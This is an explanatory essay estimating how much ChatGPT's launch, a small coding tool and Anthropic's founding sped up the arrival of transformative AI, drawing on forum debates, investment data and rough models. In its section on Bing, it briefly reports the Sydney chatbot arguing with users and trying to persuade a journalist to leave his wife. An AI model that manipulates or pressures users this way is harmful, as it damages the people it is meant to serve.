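The multiplier depends on the share of existing money, f, that was already going to AGI research. The average dollar is worth 0.1 + 0.9f as much as a dollar of AGI research. New money aimed entirely at AGI is then worth 1/(0.1 + 0.9f) times the average, which is 5 if f is 11% and 3 if f is 26%. If only half of the new money is aimed at AGI, a multiplier of 3 requires f to be about 9%. These shares are plausible for 2023, so the multiplier is reasonable if the tenfold difference is right, but Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about that difference.

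Multiplying one to two weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks, which is still less than Habryka's 8 to 16. His estimate was higher because he also thought the extra money would probably lead to more investment overall, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He didn't put a number on that chance, but a 10% chance that the race brought TAI forward by a year would add about five weeks to the expected value, which is most of the gap. A median estimate would leave this out, so part of the disagreement may be about whether to use the median or the expected value.

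Habryka thought his estimate was a good bit higher than Christiano's, but not enormously so. He was at least as worried that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race, and that regulation would be much harder once Microsoft and Google were both committed to AI. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors, and that a series of startling products could make the public want regulation. If so, some of the launch's later effects would slow AI down, but neither estimate includes a figure for this.

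### Whether so many causes can each be worth $10 billion

Before they agreed on the size of the total, Christiano had objected to Habryka's method of assigning credit. He listed other factors that affected AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and the surprising success of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He argued that if each factor deserved as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the credits would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

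He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. Variances add up, but effect sizes do not. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far investment typically strays from its average. Suppose the standard deviation is $100 billion. Its square is 10,000, in units of billions of dollars squared. A cause that typically moves investment up or down by $10 billion contributes 10 squared, or 100. So there is room for

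10,000 / 100 = 100 causes of $10 billion each

The sizes of the 100 effects add up to $1 trillion, ten times the standard deviation. The standard deviation is much smaller because some effects raise investment and others lower it, so they mostly cancel out.

The same correction applies to Habryka's calculation. He divided ChatGPT's $10 billion effect by a variation of $50 billion to $125 billion and got 8% to 20%. If the variation figures are standard deviations, ChatGPT explains only 0.6% to 4% of the variance. A $10 billion effect is therefore much less remarkable than either of them first assumed, and Habryka had less need to argue that ChatGPT was exceptional.

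The correction works fully only if the causes are independent. If every pair of them has a correlation of 0.1, the same standard deviation allows only 27 causes of $10 billion each. The causes on Christiano's list are probably correlated, since Microsoft's willingness to invest depended on OpenAI's existence and on the success of its models.

A separate problem arises when several causes are all necessary. ChatGPT needed the transformer, GPT-3.5 and a company willing to release it. If removing any one of them would have prevented the launch, the whole $10 billion can be attributed to each, for a total of $30 billion. These figures should not be added together, because each is based on what would have happened without that one cause.

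Christiano thought the dispute reflected a lasting difference between him and Habryka. He tends to think that fundamentals, such as how good the models are, decide how a technology develops, while Habryka thinks more depends on chance and particular events. This difference affects the estimate far more than the variance argument does, because it determines how soon each thinks investors would have noticed language models without ChatGPT.

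### Bing as a test

The two also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. In February 2023, Habryka thought Microsoft had accidentally tested this by releasing a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which people called Sydney after its internal codename, argued with users and tried to persuade a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggested in the discussion under *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* that Microsoft had rushed out an early version of GPT-4 trained on sample conversations, without RLHF. This would explain how Microsoft had finished in under two and a half months, since training on examples is much easier than RLHF. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering for the model, publicly described its preparation, mentioning testing and labelled examples but nothing like RLHF.

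Later reports supported parts of the theory. Microsoft confirmed in March that the chatbot used an early version of GPT-4. In June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Gwern took the warning as further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, but "further training" could also mean more training on examples.

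Habryka had already concluded from Gwern's theory that a chatbot without RLHF was not viable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Bing with RLHF, and offered to bet that if Microsoft only trained it on more examples, its failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

Comparing Bing with ChatGPT settled little because they differed in several ways. Bing used a newer model and was finished in a hurry. It also read web pages, including articles about its own strange behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Christiano thought that careful training on highly rated examples would have done much better.

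OpenAI's own products allowed a better controlled comparison. The company had sold one version of GPT-3.5 trained on examples, text-davinci-002, and a later one trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. Gwern replied that accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave, which matters a lot to a large company. This is a good objection, because the GPT-3.5 comparison did not test behavior under those conditions. Bing was tested that way, but it had too many other differences for a clean comparison.

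A clean result could have shown that RLHF was essential to a successful chatbot in early 2023, which would have raised RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect. It still would not have shown how large that effect was, or when another company would have launched a chatbot trained with RLHF.

### What companies and investors spent

Later figures make it possible to check Habryka's guesses. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, records investment in AI companies through funding rounds, share sales and takeovers.

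| Year | Total corporate AI investment | Private investment | Mergers and acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $361 billion | $145 billion | $175 billion |
| 2022 | $253 billion | $113 billion | $121 billion |
| 2023 | $201 billion | $104 billion | $82 billion |
| 2024 | $253 billion | $151 billion | $92 billion |
| 2025 | $582 billion | $345 billion | $214 billion |

Habryka's guess of about $100 billion for start-ups was very close to the $104 billion of private investment in 2023. His total is harder to check. Stanford HAI recorded $201 billion, which matches the bottom of his range. But that figure includes takeovers, which mostly change who owns a company, and leaves out companies' internal spending, which made up most of Habryka's total at the upper end.

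His upper figure was almost certainly too high. It would have required Google, Microsoft and similar firms to spend $400 billion a year on AI internally. Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time* puts the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $162 billion in 2022, for all purposes, including Amazon's warehouses. Research salaries would add to this, but not nearly enough to reach $400 billion.

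A commenter had made a similar point at the time. If four big companies each invested $50 billion in AI, with two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary, the commenter argued, each would need about 55,000 people at $300,000 a year. Their workforces were only about 100,000 to 200,000 people. The commenter guessed that the major companies would instead spend about $50 billion on AI in total.

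Adding $50 billion to the $104 billion of private investment gives about $154 billion, so another $10 billion would be a rise of 6.5%. At 72% annual growth, that rise would bring progress forward by about six weeks if investment drives all progress, and three weeks if it drives half. If the $10 billion is right, correcting the total therefore moves Christiano's answer towards the top of his range of one to four weeks.

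The $10 billion figure is much harder to verify. Total corporate investment fell by $52 billion in 2023, the first full year after the launch, but it might have fallen further without ChatGPT. The total rose or fell by $50 billion to $110 billion every year from 2021 to 2024, too much for anyone to pick out a $10 billion effect.

The largest technology companies did not raise their capital spending immediately either. S&P Global (2023) reported that Amazon expected to spend slightly more than $50 billion in 2023, down from $59 billion in 2022. Amazon was cutting back on warehouses and transport while spending more on computing, partly for generative AI. Some of the early response to ChatGPT was therefore a change in what companies bought, which total capital spending does not show.

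The boom came afterwards. Capital spending by the same five companies reached $448 billion in 2025, by Voronoi's count. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* projected that it would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. This seems to have been roughly correct. The five spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, twice as much as a year earlier, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). In October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). At their third-quarter rate, those four companies spend $10 billion every four or five days.

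The companies don't disclose how much of this spending is for AI, although Epoch AI found that their statements broadly support AI as the cause of the growth. The increase since 2022 can't all be credited to ChatGPT, because companies also spent more as models improved and revenue grew rapidly. Much of that would have happened even if someone else had launched a similar product later instead.

Christiano's suggestion to count how many dollars an event moved forward, and by how long, is more useful here. If the whole boom had started three months later without ChatGPT and then grown at the same 72% a year, spending in 2025 alone would have been about 13% ($57 billion) lower. So Habryka's estimate of $10 billion could be much too low even if his estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is too high.

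### How long the boom would have waited

The best later evidence about the delay comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in October 2025 that without ChatGPT the company would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Google already had a chatbot working internally, which became famous when an engineer came to believe it was sentient. But Pichai also said that it still had many problems and that the public would not yet have accepted it from Google. Because his company came second, he had a reason to make the gap sound small, so "a few months" may be an underestimate.

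Microsoft was also working on a chatbot before ChatGPT. Mikhail Parakhin, a manager on the Bing team, said that the chatbot, Sydney, had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without the kind of complaints that followed its wider release. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had access to the new OpenAI model in the summer of 2022. The race with Google probably brought forward the launch of a project already under way, and may explain why Microsoft went ahead despite OpenAI's warning.

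OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. The company had finished training it in August 2022, so money attracted by ChatGPT can't have paid for that training. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have drawn people's attention to AI anyway, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most about 15 weeks.

Christiano and Habryka could both start from that delay and still disagree, as a rough calculation shows. If investment drives half of progress, moving all investment forward by 15 weeks brings TAI forward by about seven and a half weeks. If the field would have made up half to two thirds of the lost time, as Christiano later guessed for a general slowdown, the acceleration falls to between two and a half and four weeks, within his range. If the field would not have caught up, and the supply of chips and trained people also moved forward, the acceleration could be the full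 15 weeks, near the top of Habryka's range.

The wait could have been longer or shorter than 15 weeks. GPT-4 might have attracted much less attention if OpenAI had offered it only to developers, and Google might have kept its chatbot private for longer than Pichai suggested. A six-month wait would raise every figure in the calculation by about 70%. If another company had released a popular chatbot before GPT-4 came out, the wait would have been shorter.

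## A small coding project by one engineer

Christiano's estimate of a few days was for one of the most influential researchers in the field. At the other extreme, a machine learning engineer was building a tool to automate part of writing code. Two commenters argued that the tool would shorten AI timelines. The engineer politely acknowledged the concern but doubted that the harm was significant.

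A reader of the exchange posted *A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation). The post assumed, as the commenters had claimed, that such projects shorten timelines, and treated the engineer's tool as an average small project taking 0.2 years of full-time work, or about 400 hours. It estimated that the project would make dangerous AI arrive sooner, shortening the lives of people now alive by about 17 years in total, or about 370 hours for every hour worked.

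### From 17 years to a fraction of a second

The 17 years can be converted back into a shift in the arrival date of TAI. Suppose TAI has a probability p of killing everyone, and the project brings it forward by Δ without changing p. Each of the world's 8 billion people then loses p × Δ of life on average, so

17 years = p × 8 billion × Δ

Seventeen years is about 536 million seconds, or 0.067 seconds per person. The project therefore brings TAI forward by 0.13 seconds if p is 50%, or by 0.67 seconds if p is 10%. If earlier arrival also makes a catastrophe more likely, that effect accounts for part of the 17 years, so the shift is even smaller. The result sounds alarming mainly because it multiplies a tiny shift by the world's population.

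The shift implied by the 17 years is roughly 100 to 500 times smaller than an equal share of the field's progress would be. Suppose 100,000 people work on AI, all contribute equally, and progress depends only on their work. A project that takes 0.2 years of one person's time then saves the field 63 seconds (0.2 years divided by 100,000). The 100,000 is a guess, but for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected about 21,800 names from a single year's papers at six leading AI conferences and journals, and many engineers never publish.

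### What one more person adds

An equal share is an average, but a project's effect depends on what it adds to the work everyone else is already doing. The two differ when each extra person adds less than the one before. This can happen because researchers duplicate each other's work, compete for the same computing power, and usually try the most promising ideas first.

For example, suppose a field's yearly progress is the square root of the number of people in it. With 10,000 people it makes 100 units of progress a year, an average of 0.01 each. One more person would add about 0.005 units, half the average, and losing any one person would reduce progress by about the same amount. Adding up these effects for all 10,000 people gives only 50 units, although together they produce 100. As with the two teams that find a method in January and March, losing one person makes little difference while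 the others are still there.

More generally, if progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of people and λ is between 0 and 1, one more person adds λ times the average contribution per person. If λ is one half, the 63 seconds become 32.

### What researchers said about halving each input

One way to estimate λ is to ask what would have happened with far fewer researchers. Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in their October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which also produced the 2047 median for machines that outperform humans at every task. Some respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been if only half as much of an input had been available over the past decade. The inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on larger training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

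On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. But they thought all five inputs had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues took the fairly even spread as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of AI progress.

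This ranking doesn't show that 1% more computing is worth more than 1% more researchers, because the survey question halved the two inputs in different ways. For computing, respondents imagined that costs had fallen about half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the cost of computing actually fell 100-fold, half as far would be a 10-fold fall, and a dollar would buy a tenth as much computing. Respondents were therefore comparing the loss of half the researchers with the loss of perhaps nine tenths of the computing a dollar buys. Researchers may matter more than computing for the same percentage change and still rank lower in this survey.

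The inputs also overlap. Researchers invent the algorithms, and funding pays for both researchers and chips, so the estimated losses can't be added together or read as separate shares of progress.

Many respondents answered 0% or 100%, more than Grace and colleagues expected, and the team suspected that some had misunderstood the question. For researcher effort, 0% means that halving the number of AI researchers worldwide would not have slowed a decade of progress, and 100% means that it would have stopped progress entirely. The other answers also varied widely. People who work in a field know what held up their own projects, and an average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate, but nobody has seen a decade of AI with half the researchers. Wording also matters. The 2047 median combines two versions of one question, and respondents put the date 17 years away in one version and 34 in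 the other.

Even a perfect answer would describe the loss of half the field, and applying it to one engineer requires assuming that the same curve holds all the way down to that scale. If it does, losing half the researchers reduces progress by 1 − (1/2)^λ, so an estimated loss of 29% implies that λ is one half.

### Newer estimates of what research labour is worth

Some newer forecasting models of AI use an equation from the economics of growth, in which progress depends on research effort but each advance makes the next one harder to find:

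growth rate of A = c × N^λ / A^β

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In this model, the quality of the algorithms depends on the total effort so far, where each year's effort is N^λ. A small project therefore saves the field the time it would take to do the same amount of work just before TAI arrives. If the field is much larger by then, the project saves much less time.

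The table applies this to a 400-hour project in a field that has 100,000 people today.

| λ | Progress lost with half the researchers | Time saved if the field stays the same size | If effort doubles yearly and TAI is 5 years away | If effort doubles yearly and TAI is 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 63 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 0.5 | 29% | 32 seconds | 5.6 seconds | 1 second |
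| 0.25 | 16% | 16 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

The 17 years imply a shift of 0.13 to 0.67 seconds, which fits the last column with λ between one half and one. Ten doublings of effort would mean about 100 million human researchers, which is impossible, but effort could grow that much if AI systems do most of the research. If effort grows more slowly, the implied shift looks too small for an average project.

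The model also assumes that the size of the field doesn't depend on the project. The four-day lead from RLHF in the earlier example lasted because investors and researchers responded to what the field had achieved. A side project that hardly anyone notices won't attract more people or money, so its lead is more likely to shrink.

The value of λ remains uncertain, partly because researchers can easily overestimate the effect of extra labour. In a discussion of a later survey about AI tools, one forecaster suspected that researchers underestimate how much smaller the gain in overall progress is than the gain in labour. *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* argues that AI systems able to complete self-contained engineering tasks of about eight hours would probably not speed up AI progress enough to shorten timelines by much. Anthropic's doubled rate of progress counts against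 the more pessimistic versions of this view.

The results also depend on how forecasters build their models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did.

### Where the work happens

One reader of the back-of-the-envelope estimate thought that using an average project as a guide could be badly misleading, because the main risk came from work that moves the frontier, most of which happened at a few large companies. The post's author agreed that if this is true, the estimate is little help in judging the engineer's tool.

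Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 people in the field work at frontier companies and produce 90% of its progress. Each of them contributes 18 times the average, and each of the others contributes about a tenth of the average. An hour of frontier work then contributes about 170 times as much as an hour of other work. These figures are invented, but Christiano's estimate of a few tenths of a percent for himself is also hundreds of times an equal share in a field of this size.

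The same reader thought that the average capabilities project might even slow AI down by distracting people from frontier work. In the example, the project delays TAI if there is more than about a 1 in 170 chance that the engineer would otherwise have spent the same hours at a frontier company. The post's author accepted that a side project could be good for this reason, but only if it replaced frontier work. Someone who codes in the evenings may otherwise have watched television. A successful side project can also speed AI up by leading its creator to a job at a frontier company or by bringing other people into the field.

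The tool itself may matter much more than the hours spent on it. The reader wondered whether researchers at the big companies could and would use it to automate part of their own work. If it made all 5,000 frontier staff 1% more productive for a year, that would equal 50 years of one person's frontier work. The engineer's 400 hours count for about 0.001 years of that work. A 1 in 40,000 chance that the companies would adopt the tool would therefore roughly double the project's expected effect. This holds only if nobody else would have supplied a similar tool that year, and large companies were already selling coding assistants.

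Estimating the engineer's effect on timelines therefore depends mostly on knowing what the engineer would otherwise have done and who would use the tool, neither of which can be inferred from the number of hours.

### Whether the argument condemns all of computing

Another commenter objected that the reasoning would apply to every improvement in computing. Computers have helped people design better computers ever since Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design, realised that nobody needed to cut each transistor's pattern out of film by hand. The commenter thought the engineer might be ignoring the warning because it was so broad, and the commenter wanted to know how this particular project was bad for the world.

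This objection doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong. Automated chip design did bring advanced AI closer, probably by far more than a side project could, so it counts as acceleration too. But the objection weakens the case for singling out the engineer, since an argument that applies equally to compilers, spreadsheets and faster processors gives no reason to stop this project in particular. The post's author replied that the calculation was never meant to persuade the engineer, and that it took as given the claim that the tool would shorten timelines.

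Coding tools might be a special case if they lead to AI systems that do AI research themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes some observers who think fully automated AI research is on its way and others who see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Even if the first group is right, a small tool has a large effect only if it improves the systems that frontier companies use.

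### Whether a small acceleration is harmful

The commenter also pointed out that the BOTEC counted only harms, a method that makes everything look bad. The post's author replied that the engineer already knew the project's main benefits, and that none seemed likely to be as large as the harm from bringing dangerous AI closer.

Later the author noticed a more serious problem. If nobody can change how likely TAI is to go well, making it arrive sooner may be good for people alive today, because they would enjoy the benefits for longer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the project doesn't change it. Bringing TAI forward by a second then shortens each person's life by a tenth of a second on average, and replaces nine tenths of a second of ordinary life with life after a successful TAI. This is worthwhile if life after TAI is at least 11% better than life now, or at least twice as good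 if the chance of catastrophe is 50%.

The answer changes again if faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose life after a successful TAI is twice as good as life now, people have 40 years left to live, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Bringing TAI forward by a year is then bad for people alive today if it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point.

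## The founding of Anthropic

In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI, a frontier company, after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, a competitor that promised to put safety first. They feared advanced AI but intended to build it. Wealthy people who shared their fear invested, and prominent figures in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply.

Guesses about Anthropic's effect on timelines vary widely. One commenter thought that, by mid-2023, the company had shortened them by three to five months. Others thought the effect was small, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that one of its early decisions lengthened timelines by a few months.

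### What the founders did before they left

Amodei led research at OpenAI for several years. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that he and several colleagues left because they had their own vision of how to make AI and what a company should stand for. Several of them had built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano thought that safety-minded people might have done harm through this work, more than through RLHF.

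According to the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer. At the time, researchers considered a model large if it was trained on a few dozen chips. Some colleagues argued for scaling up in smaller steps. Amodei replied that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible, but delay releasing the model and use its lead to make it safe.

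Hao concluded that no other company would have put such sums into scaling before ChatGPT. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed from this history that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and gave Amodei's circle much of the credit. But Dean's proposal shows that scaling had supporters inside Google by 2020. A defender of the company accepted that GPT-3 had shortened timelines but still thought that the sooner GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, the better.

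Delaying a chatbot by a few years would have delayed TAI by much less, since chips would have kept improving in the meantime. Whatever the size of that delay, it can't be attributed to the founding of Anthropic, because GPT-3 would exist even if its makers had stayed at OpenAI. The effect of founding the company has to come from what happened after 2021.

### How a competitor shortens timelines

A new competitor can bring TAI forward without inventing anything. Suppose a company has a finished model and is deciding when to release it. Each extra month of testing improves the product by less than the month before, and gives competitors more time to launch first. The company should release when the value of another month falls below the expected loss from a competitor launching first.

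To put invented numbers on this, say that the first month of waiting is worth $400 million and that the value halves every two months. Each rival has a 5% chance per month of launching first, which would cost the company $1 billion, so each rival makes a month's delay $50 million more expensive. With n rivals, the company waits for

2 × log₂(400 / 50n) months

| Rivals close behind | Months the company waits | Months lost to the latest rival |
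|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | – |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The second rival shortens testing by two months, and the fifth by less than three weeks. So a new company matters much more if the leader had almost no competition before than if the field was already crowded. Most of the disagreement about Anthropic in 2023 was about how much competition OpenAI had faced before Anthropic was founded.

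Competition can also work through investors, because a second company with a good model shows investors that the leader can be challenged. One commenter argued that the later start-ups Inflection and xAI began only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. Another thought they would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. That is plausible for xAI, which began in 2023. Inflection began in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so its founders must have had another reason, which may or may not have been Anthropic.

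In May 2023 Anthropic released a version of its chatbot, Claude, that could read about 75,000 words at once, far more than GPT-4 could. That November OpenAI announced a GPT-4 model with a slightly larger capacity. OpenAI seems to have been responding to Claude, although longer inputs were such an obvious improvement that it would surely have added them eventually.

### Three to five months

The estimate in months came in reply to *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which Holden Karnofsky published in June 2023. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and his playbook recommended four ways to make advanced AI go better, including a "successful, careful AI lab" that competes at the frontier but takes the risks seriously. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.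 In a footnote, he wrote that they would still be married if he disagreed sharply with the company's strategy.

A commenter objected that a company like Anthropic makes everybody else hurry. The commenter guessed that, over the previous nine months, Anthropic's existence had led to two significant new features that would not otherwise have appeared, and had shortened timelines by three to five months. The commenter was probably simeon_c, a forum user from the safety organisation SaferAI, who later made the same argument about Claude 3, Anthropic's 2024 model.

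Most of the three to five months came from the belief that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. The commenter argued that almost nobody else was close and that Google had not been a serious player for seven months, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at ChatGPT's level for longer, and then at GPT-4's level without adding tools such as the ability to run code. The commenter also distrusted the reply that others would have done the same thing anyway, because it assumes too much knowledge of what would have happened without Anthropic and ignores effects that are hard to calculate, such as one more strong company encouraging investors to believe that competition is possible.

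Karnofsky agreed about the direction of the effect but thought it was small. He expected every company to face plenty of pressure regardless of what any one of them did. He also thought it was a big leap to conclude that a product coming out some months earlier would make TAI arrive the same number of months earlier. He argued that research would have continued if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, and that the companies that mattered most already had enough money to go at nearly full speed.

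Karnofsky described two ways in which investment might respond to a launch. In the first, ChatGPT created as much excitement as investors could act on, and after that only time limited how fast money and people arrived. An earlier launch would then make everything happen sooner. In the second, investment depends on the best AI that people can see. The date of ChatGPT's launch would then hardly matter, because GPT-4 would have impressed people just as much in March 2023. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

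This reply takes the release date of GPT-4 as fixed, but the commenter thought Anthropic had moved that date too. Karnofsky had the impression from press reports that OpenAI had rushed out features it would otherwise have bundled with GPT-4, which would affect only ChatGPT's date. Neither had direct evidence about how OpenAI made the decision. Another forum user suggested, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, Anthropic had a large effect on ChatGPT's date, but nobody in the discussion could confirm the suggestion.

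The commenter gave no calculation, so the best available check is to compare the figure with other evidence. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when the nine months began, so pressure from Anthropic could have changed its release date but not when it was trained.

The implied change in speed is also very large. If the field had needed another three to five months to get as far without Anthropic, nine months of progress would have taken 12 to 14 months. Anthropic, which released its first product in the seventh of those nine months, would have made the whole field move 33% to 56% faster. Three to five months is 13 to 22 weeks, while Habryka, who was on the high side of the earlier argument, put the effect of the whole ChatGPT launch at 8 to 16 weeks, and it is hard to see how hurrying the launch could have had a bigger effect than the launch itself.

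A smaller estimate is consistent with these checks. If Anthropic brought both releases, and the investment that followed them, forward by three to five months, TAI would arrive two to five weeks sooner. This estimate uses the same rough calculation as for ChatGPT's launch and assumes that the field later makes up part of the lost time. If Anthropic brought the releases forward by only one month, TAI would arrive about a week sooner.

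The commenter expected the effect to grow, because earlier products bring earlier investment, more demand for chips and AI that helps build better AI. The commenter therefore treated the delay to a product as a lower limit on the delay to TAI. Karnofsky answered that nearly all of those things would happen before TAI anyway, and that moving them all by three months would move TAI by at most three months. He is right unless the early start permanently changed how fast investment grows, the same condition that applied to RLHF. Karnofsky added that an earlier launch also draws policymakers' attention sooner, and that regulation may depend on elapsed time even more than research does.

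Karnofsky's defence supports helping Anthropic in 2023 much more than it supports founding the company in 2021, when there were fewer competitors and a new one would have mattered more. He said he had been considerably more negative about careful frontier companies in mid-2022, because he was then worried about this kind of acceleration, and that he became more positive because ChatGPT had already happened.

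### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Amodei describes the same months differently. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and chose not to release it because it feared starting a race. After OpenAI had started one, Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV. Amodei said in early 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He had earlier told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company could arguably have seized "the ChatGPT moment", and that waiting had real commercial consequences.

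His claim and the commenter's estimate don't contradict each other, because they use different baselines. Amodei compared what Anthropic did with what it could have done. The commenter compared the world with Anthropic to a world without it, where there was no Claude for anyone to release early. Holding Claude back therefore prevented an acceleration that only Anthropic's existence had made possible. The decision deserves credit, and critics of the company on the forums have given it some, but it can't mean that founding Anthropic slowed AI overall.

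People at OpenAI may have heard about the demonstration. If they knew how good Claude was, keeping it from the public would have done little to prevent a race with the one competitor that mattered. The size of the gain from withholding Claude is also uncertain, since it depends on how soon Claude would have been ready for the public and how many people would have noticed a product from a little-known company.

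### The case for working at the frontier

Defenders of the company mostly accept that it speeds AI up a little, but they think the benefits are larger. Karnofsky argued in 2023 that even basic precautions could improve the odds that the first very capable systems behave well, so alignment isn't simply solved or unsolved. If so, it matters whether the company that builds those systems first takes such precautions.

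Amodei's main example of Anthropic's influence is its responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security and release conditions as its models become more dangerous. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first to publish one and that the other companies followed within months. A company far behind the frontier would have found it harder to set that example, because rivals could have dismissed its rules as easy to follow for a company with no dangerous models to sell.

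By July 2025 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, and he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the AI race can't be treated as a coordination problem because too many of the people building AI want to race. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a narrower reason for joining. He wanted to help write the document that describes the character and values Claude should have, though he was not confident that Anthropic was the best place for him.

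Critics doubt both the example Anthropic sets and its influence on regulation. simeon_c argued that the scaling policies ignored what other industries know about managing risk, and that calling them "responsible" would mislead policymakers if the remaining chance of catastrophe was as high as 1%. The commenter on Karnofsky's playbook predicted that a company which needs investors and talented staff will end up opposing any rule that substantially slows it down. Karnofsky thought this was far from obvious, since large companies have often supported regulation that slowed their whole industry. Critics have since accused Anthropic of lobbying against strong rules, while others on the same forums think it has been friendlier to regulation than its competitors.

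Karnofsky himself raised one of the better objections. He wrote that until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, there is nearly always an argument for moving as fast as possible and raising money now to do good later. Someone who helps such a company has to trust its leaders, and he saw no failsafe way to decide whether to trust them.

Some people object to weighing harms against benefits at all, because everyone in the field could excuse a contribution that way. Karnofsky replied that most people building AI don't worry about extinction, so they won't stop because the worried minority does. One of Anthropic's early investors denied that AI would have come much more slowly without his money, but he accepted the criticism as fair under a decision theory in which people choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do.

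### Where the staff would have gone

Karnofsky thinks one company makes little difference to timelines, partly because most of Anthropic's researchers would presumably have done similar work at OpenAI or Google if Anthropic had never existed. Samin disputed this in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, arguing that dozens of people do capabilities research at Anthropic who would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation for safety has brought people into capabilities research who would otherwise have stayed out.

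The effect depends on how many there are and who they are. Suppose, again only for illustration, that frontier companies employ 5,000 people, that 1,000 of them work at Anthropic, and that progress rises with the square root of the total.

| Staff who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier work | Extra time needed for a year of progress without them |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2 days |
| 200 | 1 week |
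| 1,000 | 6 weeks |

Samin's "dozens" belong in the top row, so he is describing a small effect by headcount, though their influence could be larger. If two dozen of those people each contributed as much as Christiano thought he had, about 0.3% of all progress, the total would be about 7%, or nearly four weeks a year.

Splitting up a strong team may also slow its work. When Anthropic was founded, OpenAI lost several of the people who knew most about training large models. Two companies that keep secrets from each other also repeat each other's experiments. Neither the three-to-five-month estimate nor Karnofsky's reply accounts for this slowdown, which could plausibly cancel part of the effect of competition in the first year or two.

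### Once the company led

Fortune has since described Anthropic as one of the leading rivals to OpenAI and Google, and by 2026 its models were at the frontier. This changes the estimate of how much Anthropic accelerates AI, because the company can now advance the frontier directly as well as frighten others into moving faster. In early 2023 its models were behind OpenAI's, so deleting them would not have set the frontier back. When a company's best model is three months ahead of anyone else's, deleting it sets the frontier back by up to three months.

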